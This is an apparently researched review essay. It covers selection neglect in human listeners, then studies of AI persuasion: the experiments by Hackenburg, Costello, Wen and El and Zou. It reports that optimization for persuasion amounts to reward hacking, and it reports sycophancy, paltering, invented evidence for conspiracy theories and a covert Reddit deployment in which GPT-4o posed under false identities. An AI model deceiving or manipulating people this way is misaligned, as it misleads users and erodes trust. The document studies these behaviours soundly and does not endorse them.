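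When a listener is more discerning, a convincing argument remains useful evidence even if the speaker searched much longer for it. If only one false argument in a thousand would convince the listener, a speaker who tried a hundred of them would find a convincing one less than 10% of the time, and the likelihood ratio would still be about 10.

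## Whether listeners allow for what they are not told

A listener can correct for a filter only after noticing that some evidence is missing. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people notice, mostly with games in which everyone knows how the evidence was chosen. Many players still take what they see at face value, an error called selection neglect.

### Guessing what silence means

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory of unraveling in a laboratory and found that many listeners weren't suspicious enough of silence. In each round, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and could either show it to a listener or say nothing, but couldn't lie. The listener then guessed the number and earned more the closer the guess was, while the sender earned more the higher it was. In theory, senders should show every number above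 1.

Jin and colleagues had 324 people play 45 rounds each, with a new random partner every round. Senders revealed a 5 in 95% of cases, a 4 in 94%, a 3 in 81%, a 2 in 44% and a 1 in 11%. Unraveling was therefore incomplete, because senders hid a 2 or a 1 more often than they revealed it.

Since many 2s stayed hidden, a listener who always assumed the lowest number would have guessed too low. In the groups that got no feedback, the average hidden number was 1.77 and the average guess was 2.26. A listener who inferred nothing from silence would have guessed 3, so these listeners made about 60% of the necessary correction.

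The third group learned the true number after every round. Its guesses also started too high, but were almost exactly right by the end.

| Group | Average guess after silence, rounds 1–15 | True average | Average guess after silence, rounds 31–45 | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 2.33 | 1.81 | 2.18 | 1.59 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 2.46 | 1.88 | 2.09 | 1.67 |
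| Feedback, changing roles | 2.19 | 1.90 | 1.50 | 1.46 |

Other changes did little. Listeners playing for ten times the money lost about the same share of their possible earnings. Telling people after 45 rounds how often senders had revealed each number didn't improve their guesses either.

The players understood silence much better as senders than as listeners. Without feedback, senders estimated that listeners guessed about 2.2 after silence, which was nearly right, so a sender with a 2 had good reason to hide it. But as listeners, the players estimated that senders revealed a 2 around 30% of the time, when the true figure was between 42% and 50%, so they thought silence concealed more 2s than it did. In two of the three groups, people switched between the roles at random, but practice at hiding low numbers didn't teach them to suspect that others were doing the same.

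Jin and colleagues point out that buyers soon learn whether a cereal is crunchy but seldom find out how clean a restaurant's kitchen is. They also cite Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), who found that film companies tend to withhold their weaker films from critics before release, and that audiences don't fully allow for this.

### Evidence that never comes to mind

The listeners might have forgotten about the hidden numbers, or remembered them and corrected badly. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) describes an experiment that could distinguish between these explanations. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and said whether they thought the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding others only if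 there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a test on it before starting.

In one round, people who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, and such numbers average 70, so the best estimate for all six was 110. The mean answer was 119. A control group that saw the missing numbers displayed as 70s gave a mean answer of 110, so difficulty with arithmetic didn't explain the first group's error.

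Few people consistently made the half correction that an answer of 119 suggests. Enke estimated which rule each participant followed across eight such tasks. About half (53%) had a reasonably stable rule, and 87% of those either corrected fully or ignored the missing numbers. Those without a stable rule also corrected too little on average. Jin and colleagues found a similar split when they estimated how naive each listener was.

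Another version removed the selection problem by having the computer choose at random which four of the eight numbers to show. The best policy was to count each missing number as 100, but many people still averaged only the four they could see. They seem to have forgotten that there were any others. They can't have been misjudging the filter, because the numbers they saw were a fair sample.

Neglect also increased when the visible numbers were harder to work with. Enke measured neglect on a scale from 0, for a full correction, to 1, for none. When every number above 100 was a 130, people who had guessed "above" scored 0.13 on average. When the high numbers were a mixture such as 104, 128 and 148, the average was more than 0.2 higher, even though the missing numbers were all 70s in both versions. Enke's explanation is that calculating with the visible numbers leaves people less attention for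 the missing ones.

### Learning only from people who went ahead

Evidence can be selected without anyone meaning to hide it. People deciding whether to start a business can ask those who started one, but nobody knows how the abandoned ideas would have turned out. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) recreated this problem as an investment game.

A project succeeds if three ten-sided dice add up to at least 22. An investor sees one die before deciding, and can also consult a record of past projects. The record contains only projects that other people funded after looking at a different die. When the investor's die shows a 6, the project has only a 15% chance of success. But if the others fund a project only when their own die shows 6 or more, 30% of the projects in the record with the investor's 6 will have succeeded. Investing costs €1 and a success pays €3.40, so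 the investor needs a success rate of just over 29% to break even. An investor who relied on the 30% figure would therefore invest, and would lose money on average.

Barron and colleagues ran the game with 192 people in Berlin. All of them knew the dice rule, so they didn't need the record. The best policy was to invest only on a 9 or 10, which is 20% of the possible values. By the last five rounds, people whose record included every project invested on 28% of values, and people who saw only the funded ones invested on 36%. When the experimenters replaced one player in each group of three with a computer that could see all the dice and funded only successes, the figure rose to 42%. The computer's choices made the record more misleading to anyone who took it at face value.

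The bias disappeared when everyone in a group looked at the same die. The record then contained all or none of the projects with a given value, so its success rates were accurate. A filter does less harm when listeners can see the feature it selects on.

In a simpler online version, Barron and colleagues also offered each person lotteries with stated odds, some matching the true chances of success and others matching the misleading record. By comparing the choices, they classified about 80% of 202 people as at least partly naive. Only 3% invested exactly as they did in the lotteries with the true odds and differently from how they did in the lotteries that matched the record. Barron and colleagues also cite Koehler and Mercer (2009), who found that neither novice nor expert investors allowed for fund companies advertising only their best-performing funds.

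### One side of a lawsuit

These experiments used numbers, but those in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) used arguments. Students read about six legal disputes. In one, a union representative had insisted on talking to a drugstore's employees on the shop floor, a manager had called the police, and the representative was suing the drugstore chain for false arrest. Some students read only the plaintiff's argument and some only the defendant's. They then predicted how many of 20 jurors, who had read both, sided with the plaintiff. The instructions stressed that the jurors had seen more than the students had.

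Students who read only the plaintiff's side predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, compared with 9.5 among those who read only the defendant's side and 11.3 among those who read both. The gap between the one-sided groups was wider when actors playing lawyers delivered longer speeches on videotape, with averages of 12.6 and 7.7.

In all six written cases, people who read only the plaintiff's side predicted more votes for the plaintiff than people who read only the defendant's side did. By conservation of expected evidence, hearing one side should instead move listeners towards it in some disputes and away from it in others, with little shift on average.

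Reading only one side also made students more confident. Brenner and colleagues asked students for a range they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. The average range was 10.4 votes wide for those who had read one side and 11.1 for those who had read both, although the one-sided predictions were no more accurate overall. A single advocate's story is consistent, and people seem to take consistency as a sign that they know enough. In a later experiment, 60% of students who had read one side expected the opposite, that reading the other side would make them more confident.

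The bias was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments. If that holds more widely, one-sided argument will mislead people most on questions that are hard to decide.

### When a reminder is enough

If people neglect missing evidence because they don't think of it, a reminder should help. Enke added a one-line hint telling participants to pay attention to the numbers the computer wasn't showing them. Average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30, and median neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.10. Enke describes this as a reduction of about half.

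Brenner and colleagues asked some students, before they made a prediction, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Asking this reduced the gap between the predictions of the two sides' readers from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, those asked expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker. The students who weren't asked had probably not thought about the opponent's case, rather than assumed it was poor.

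In the investment game, Barron and colleagues tried leading questions designed to expose the mistake and an extra table that drew attention to the missing projects, but neither made people less naive. Using two dice instead of three reduced the bias, though most of it remained. The reminders probably failed because the correction was much harder to calculate than in Enke's experiment. Enke's participants knew what to do once they remembered the missing numbers, since almost 80% could say what numbers below or above 100 average. An investor who distrusts the record but can't work out the odds for three dice has no better estimate to use.

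Feedback has also had mixed results. It helped Jin's listeners over 45 rounds, but Enke's participants neglected the missing numbers just as much after six practice tasks with feedback. Six tasks may have been too few. The hidden numbers also varied by chance, so a participant who ignored them sometimes got close to the right answer anyway.

Listeners seem to do better in the Stick Contest, where many became less confident in a claim when they saw a weak stick offered for it. But Barnett and colleagues had first asked everyone which stick an advocate would show, and that question may have reminded participants that advocates choose their evidence. The researchers say they weren't trying to show that people reason this way spontaneously.

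### From numbers to arguments

Knowing that a speaker is partisan evidently doesn't ensure that people think about what the speaker left out, since Jin's senders had an obvious motive to hide low numbers and Brenner's students knew they were reading one party's case. Listeners might still do better with arguments than with numbers in one respect, because everyone has met salesmen and lawyers, whereas Enke's computer had no motive to arouse suspicion.

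In other respects, it is harder to allow for what an argument leaves out. Enke's participants could count the missing numbers and knew their average, but a listener to a speech doesn't know how many objections the speaker has left out or how serious they are. Barnett and colleagues note that the strength of a verbal argument, unlike the length of a stick, has no agreed scale, so it is harder to tell when an advocate's best point is disappointing. If awkward numbers leave people less attention for what is missing, a long and intricate argument may do the same, though Enke didn't test this.

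Even when a weak verbal argument lowers people's belief in its conclusion, they may not be thinking about how the argument was selected. Brown University (2011) reported that the psychologists Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman found the weak evidence effect with written arguments too. One of their examples mentions a Senate bill offering a $250 tax credit to people who buy a hybrid or electric car. Readers may infer that there is no better reason to buy one. But the small credit may also distract them from other reasons, in which case their belief would drop because they ignored what they weren't told.

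Brenner's experiments are the closest to ordinary argument, but the students in them predicted other people's verdicts instead of reaching their own. The missing side was also unusually easy to imagine, because the arguments contained no new facts or surprising reasoning. A student who stopped to think could have guessed most of what the drugstore chain would say. Someone reading Velikovsky for the first time can remember that historians disagree with him and still not know how good their reply is, much like the investor who distrusts the record but can't calculate the odds.

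## How persuasive AI systems have become, and what optimizing for persuasion does to accuracy

The persuaders in the experiments on selection neglect were weak, either a stranger with a number to hide or a single page of legal argument. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can argue with a listener on almost any subject for as long as the listener likes. Since 2025, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities have measured how much these conversations change people's views and how accurate the models' claims are.

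### Against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with people who are unusually good at persuasion. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't say whether the partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

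The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters (four of them world champions), canvassers from a professional fundraising firm, and the best performers from a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them |
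|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by only about one point, which could easily have been chance.

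The fourth experiment measured behaviour by having people talk to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, then decide how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that results for fractions of a pound may not carry over to ordinary donations. People were giving away real money, but they had received it only for taking part, and giving an extra 21 pence of it is much easier than setting up a monthly payment.

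### Why volume seems to be the cause

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it match their length and speed. A debater's typical reply was 54 words long and took 95 seconds, while the AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds, the difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. If the AI had been better at choosing what to say, it should have kept some of its lead.

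The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far each group moved people. After allowing for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. The restriction lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by only about 7 points.

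This is good evidence that the number of claims matters, but not that it explains everything. The restriction made the AI slower as well as briefer, which also gave people more time to think of objections. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a new total of only four or five. The coached debaters did as well as a restricted AI that made about 12, so each of their claims must have been more persuasive, or they must have persuaded people in some other way.

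Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little weight. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener finds convincing, in which case the AI is doing the clever arguer's search in front of the listener. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, as in Petty and Cacioppo's peripheral route to persuasion. The number would be a poor sign here, because a model trained on much of the internet can produce 37 favourable facts about most policies.

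The people in these experiments also seemed unable to tell which claims were accurate. Whether they felt that the persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were wrong (a correlation of 0.05). The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested which methods make an AI more persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers assigned the models' persuasion strategies at random, then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims with an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals.

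Giving the models personal information about the listener added only 0.4 points on average, although many people had feared that AI would persuade by tailoring arguments to each listener. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Instructions made more difference. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners favour, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's experiences, did worse than the instruction to be persuasive.

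The researchers also tried two ways of training for persuasion. In the first, they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the second, they trained a separate model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The reward model made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

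The table shows how these and two other changes affected persuasion and accuracy, both in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the reply the reward model preferred | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 (may be chance) | +4.9 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
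| Telling a model to use invented facts, not just facts | −0.7 (may be chance) | −2.5 |

Instructing the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts also reduced the share of its claims that were accurate, from 78% under other instructions to 62%.

Overall, the fact-checker rated 81% of claims accurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in the average conversation. Those combinations also produced about 22 claims per conversation instead of 5.6. Multiplying these averages gives about five accurate claims and one inaccurate claim in an ordinary conversation, and about 15 accurate claims and six or seven inaccurate ones in the most persuasive conversations.

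Hackenburg and colleagues can't say whether the inaccurate claims helped to persuade people or were only a side effect of making so many claims, but they lean towards the second explanation. Telling a model to invent facts made it less accurate without making it more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones weren't more persuasive either. A model that has to keep making factual claims may run out of accurate ones.

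If so, developers should be able to reduce this loss of accuracy. Imitating persuasive conversations made models more accurate. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate.

### Selecting on a proxy

The reward model scored replies by how far they would shift opinion, regardless of accuracy. When the quality developers want is hard to measure, they often have to select for a proxy, which is something easier to measure that usually goes with that quality. Under enough selection, the proxy can stop tracking the quality, because anything that raises the proxy is kept whether or not it helps with the original goal. One name for this is Goodhart's law. When an AI system scores well on the proxy while doing worse at the real goal, researchers call it reward hacking.

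Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of a model's drafts contain a made-up statistic, and that readers find 40% of those drafts convincing but only 20% of the others. If the developer keeps only the convincing drafts, 18% of them will contain a made-up statistic. If the developer then trains the model to write like the kept drafts and repeats the process, the odds of a made-up statistic double with each round of selection. After four rounds, 64% of the kept drafts will contain one. This can happen even if the developer never asks for made-up statistics and the model has no intention to deceive.

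Training for persuasion could make a model less accurate even if the inaccuracy in the 2025 experiments was only a side effect and the made-up statistics weren't what convinced readers. If long drafts are more convincing and also contain more errors, selecting convincing drafts will increase the errors.

Selection can also lower the share of drafts with made-up statistics. If readers check the statistics and find only 10% of these drafts convincing, the share falls from 10% to about 5% in the first round. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes this point about references. An answer can look well sourced without being so, but raters will notice only if they look up the sources, a laborious step that systems for collecting people's preferences leave out.

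### Training on approval

Most chatbots go through a form of this selection. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well on the reward model. The developer wants correct answers, but the ratings come from people with limited time, and the reward model only approximates those ratings.

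Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models more accurate or only more convincing. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and a person had three minutes to decide whether the answer was correct. After the training, people approved the model's answers more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. When the model was wrong, people accepted its answer 41% of the time before the training and 65% of the time afterwards. On a programming task, this rate rose from 30% to 48%.

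The trained model got better at defending wrong answers. It made up evidence that sounded more relevant, quoted the passage selectively and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that people wrote for them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the model's mistakes misled people much less often, which suggests that the problem came from rewarding a proxy for correctness.

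These results now look unreliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They corrected the bugs in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. The figures above are therefore not a reliable measure of what ordinary training does.

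Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. Other evidence supports a milder version of the problem, in which models tell people what they want to hear. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters tended to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that people couldn't rely on it. OpenAI could fix this because users noticed the flattery. A convincing wrong answer is harder to notice, and the developer's own staff may believe it.

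### Competing for an audience

A business that uses AI to write its advertisements wants to win more customers than its rivals, which is a simpler aim than approval. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this competition with two small models. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for real products, and 20 simulated customers, played by another AI, chose the pitch they preferred. The researchers then trained each model on the winning pitches. They did the same with election messages and social media posts about news stories.

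Training usually made the messages a little more popular. It also made misleading or harmful content more common in nine of the ten comparisons that El and Zou report, although they had instructed the models to be truthful. In one example, the original pitch for a watch case didn't mention the case's material. After training, the model described a "soft and flexible silicone material" that wasn't in the product description.

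Some of the increases were small in absolute terms. The biggest, a 189% rise in disinformation in one model's social media posts, was from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. The other model's false descriptions in sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, while disinformation in its social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. An AI made all these judgments, although human evaluators validated its accuracy.

El and Zou also asked people to choose between that model's sales pitches from before and after training. People chose the later ones 56% of the time, so the training made the pitches more persuasive to real people as well as simulated ones. But the one clear fall in disinformation shows that competing for an audience doesn't always reward falsehood.

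### Arguing back

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI was instructed to change people's minds about matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some participants thought they were talking to a person, and others knew it was an AI. Those who knew argued less, and the AI persuaded them more.

Participants seem to have thought that arguing with the AI was pointless. In pilot studies, people said that an AI has no real opinions or that its position is fixed in advance, so they had little hope of changing its mind. When Tomaino and a colleague told people that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it, they argued more and the AI's advantage over a supposed human shrank. The advantage also disappeared when people read a message they couldn't answer.

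Arguing can protect a false opinion as well as a true one, because each objection makes people think of another reason for holding it. Mercier and Sperber found that people are lazy and biased when producing reasons for their own side, so they may sometimes be better off listening quietly to an AI. But if the AI argues only one side, nobody except the listener is there to mention what it has left out.

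This effect probably doesn't explain the AI's lead over the debaters, because those listeners didn't know whether they were talking to a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, fast messages may also have given people less chance to argue. But they note that opinions people adopt without much thought usually fade sooner, and the AI's effects didn't fade faster than the human persuaders' did.

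### Outside the laboratory

All these effects faded. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed people from their later experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, people who had talked to the AI were no longer detectably more generous with a new £1 bonus.

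A persuader outside the laboratory also has to get people to talk. Participants in these experiments had signed up for paid surveys. Elsewhere, only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions an American campaign that used chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 midterm elections and got replies from only 1.7% of them. Even if all of those who replied had moved by the 13 points seen in the laboratory, the average shift among everyone texted would have been about 0.2 points.

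The cost of reaching people also limits how much money AI can save a campaign, so the saving is useful but not transformative. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

Tadepalli looked for signs of large real-world effects and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the advertisements had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Foreign influence operations don't seem to have done any better. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five, none of which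 had reached much of a real audience. Some had used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts.

This is reasonable evidence against a huge effect, but it can't rule out a modest one, because many things move an election by a few points. An advertisement made with AI is also a one-way message, so it lacks the conversation that made AI so persuasive in the experiments. OpenAI can report only the operations it discovers. Tadepalli also asks whether readers have seen any effective AI persuasion online, but people are unlikely to recognise it if the account posting it passes for human.

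Linch describes how a team in Zurich secretly tested GPT-4o on people who hadn't agreed to take part. The team had it post under false identities on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Its accounts were more successful than about 98% of the forum's users. They also lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. The researchers dropped the study after a backlash. The forum's readers were unusual because they had come looking for arguments. Despite this result, Linch thinks AI is somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and capturing attention.

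The shortage of willing listeners is mainly a problem for campaigns and others who have to approach strangers. Hundreds of millions of people already start conversations with chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to find an audience for the views the chatbot expresses. The company can also reach the same people repeatedly, but nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would keep the persuasive effect from fading or make it grow.

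## Whether AI persuades better for true claims than for false ones

The truth advantage is how much more a persuader shifts people's beliefs when arguing for a true claim than for a false one. If an AI system has no such advantage, being convinced by it is no evidence that its claim is true.

True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, and a false case may contain mistakes that listeners can notice. But a persuader willing to invent evidence can make a false case look just as good. Since 2025, several research groups have tested which effect is stronger by having an AI argue one side with no opponent.

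### Both sides of a conspiracy theory

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. These participants then discussed the theory with an AI instructed to argue either for or against it, and rated their belief again. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence for its side.

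The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Average belief in a theory rose by 13.6 points when the AI promoted it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it. An AI fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so promoting a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood. The 1.5-point difference between the two effects could easily be chance, but the margin of error rules out an advantage of more than about one point for arguing against the theories.

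The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, which promoted the theories just as readily and about as successfully. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

True claims had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promoting one moved only 7% that far and more often produced small changes. If people act on a belief only when they are fairly sure of it, the large changes may matter more than the average.

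People preferred the AI that was misleading them, rating its arguments as stronger and saying it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI also rose more than it did among people who heard the case against. People rated the two versions as about equally unbiased.

After the promoting conversations, the researchers warned people that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started. The participant who worried about chemtrails ended at 10%. This shows that the new beliefs could be reversed, but under ideal conditions. The correction came within minutes, from an AI that had read the whole earlier conversation, and people misled outside an experiment will seldom get that kind of help.

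### Misleading people with true statements

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This is close to a direct test of the clever arguer in Yudkowsky's parable, who may leave things out but not lie.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when promoting | Change in belief when arguing against | False claims when promoting | False claims when arguing against |
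|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The truthful-only instruction reduced the effect of promoting a theory by about two thirds and hardly changed the effect of arguing against one. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of promoting conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory, often because it began setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

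In the other 85%, belief must have risen by nearly 8 points to produce the overall average of 4.6. So a little under half of the reduction came from the model failing to argue its side, and the rest from an honest case being less convincing. The model may also have failed mainly on the theories with the least evidence or argument behind them, in which case those 8 points come from theories that were easier to argue for.

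An AI that mostly kept to the truth could therefore still make people more confident of something false. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. According to Costello and colleagues, the model seemed to do this by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true claims side by side so that they implied a false conclusion. A few of its claims were still false, but its persuasiveness doesn't seem to have depended on them. Even in the first two experiments, where the model was free to lie, the most accurate quarter of the promoting conversations raised belief by about 11 points, nearly as much as the average.

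These listeners didn't necessarily show selection neglect. The consent form said some information might be inaccurate, but they rated the AI as slightly more unbiased than biased, so most of them probably didn't know there was a filter to correct for. They were like the listener who believes the speaker chose in advance which three coin flips to report, when the speaker is naming only the heads.

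Training can make paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, more harmful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how several kinds of misleading statement by an AI assistant affected users' decisions in a marketplace task. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the harm from paltering nearly doubled, and paltering overtook unverified claims as the most harmful kind. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that language models are also vulnerable, often accepting conclusions that selected true statements suggest but don't establish.

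### When the model refuses its side

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues used four leading models with their ordinary safeguards and again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | Change in belief | Share of its supporting claims that were false |
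|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and openly refused in another 16%, so people believed the theory less after talking to it. The other three models were about as effective at promoting theories as at arguing against them, although Claude was somewhat better at promoting them and Gemini at arguing against them. Claude's claims were false half as often as Grok's, but Claude changed people's beliefs at least as much, which is further evidence that most of the persuasion did not come from false claims.

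True claims had a large advantage with GPT-5.2 because of how the model behaved, regardless of how well listeners could tell good arguments from bad ones. This kind of advantage depends on the developer wanting it and on the model being right about which claims are false. The participants' theories ranged from a faked Moon landing to a laboratory origin for COVID-19, and a model that refuses to argue for the second may not be helping people reach the truth.

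### What people would repeat

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. These answers showed a large truth advantage. After people heard the case against a theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the share who would post in favour rose by only about 9 points, and when Gemini did, it rose by 4. All three of these increases could have been due to chance.

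Beliefs moved about equally far in both directions, so changes in belief don't explain the difference. Arguments against a theory even changed the posts of people whose opinion hadn't moved. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sharing claims that may be false, because they don't want to spread falsehoods or damage their reputation.

If so, the filter that audiences apply when they pass things on may favour the truth, unlike the one that spreads the best pseudohistory. But the participants knew they were writing about a conspiracy theory, which is embarrassing to be wrong about. They might be less cautious with a false claim that sounds respectable. The posts were also hypothetical, because the researchers didn't want to cause anyone to publish a falsehood.

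### Quiz questions with money at stake

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with definite answers, covering trivia, illusions and forecasts, and paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers told the persuader to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

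| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right answer | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| Human | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans, whether it was truthful or deceptive. Its truthful arguments raised accuracy by 12 points and its deceptive ones lowered it by 15, which makes falsehood look slightly more persuasive. But Liu and colleagues point out that people who already get 70% right have less room to improve than to get worse.

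We can allow for this by calculating what share of the wrong answers each persuader corrected and what share of the right answers they made wrong. Out of 100 answers, 30 would have been wrong without help, and Claude corrected about 12 of them, or 41%. It changed 15 of the 70 that would have been right to wrong answers, or 22%. The figures for the human persuaders are 26% and 11%. On this measure, which assumes that arguments never backfire, both Claude and the humans were roughly twice as likely to change an answer when arguing for the right one. DeepSeek v3, which Liu and colleagues tested later on a partly different set of questions, had a smaller advantage when arguing for right answers, at 34% to 23%.

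The measure may overstate how well people judged the arguments. Someone who would have answered wrongly was more likely to be guessing, and so easier to persuade, than someone who knew the answer.

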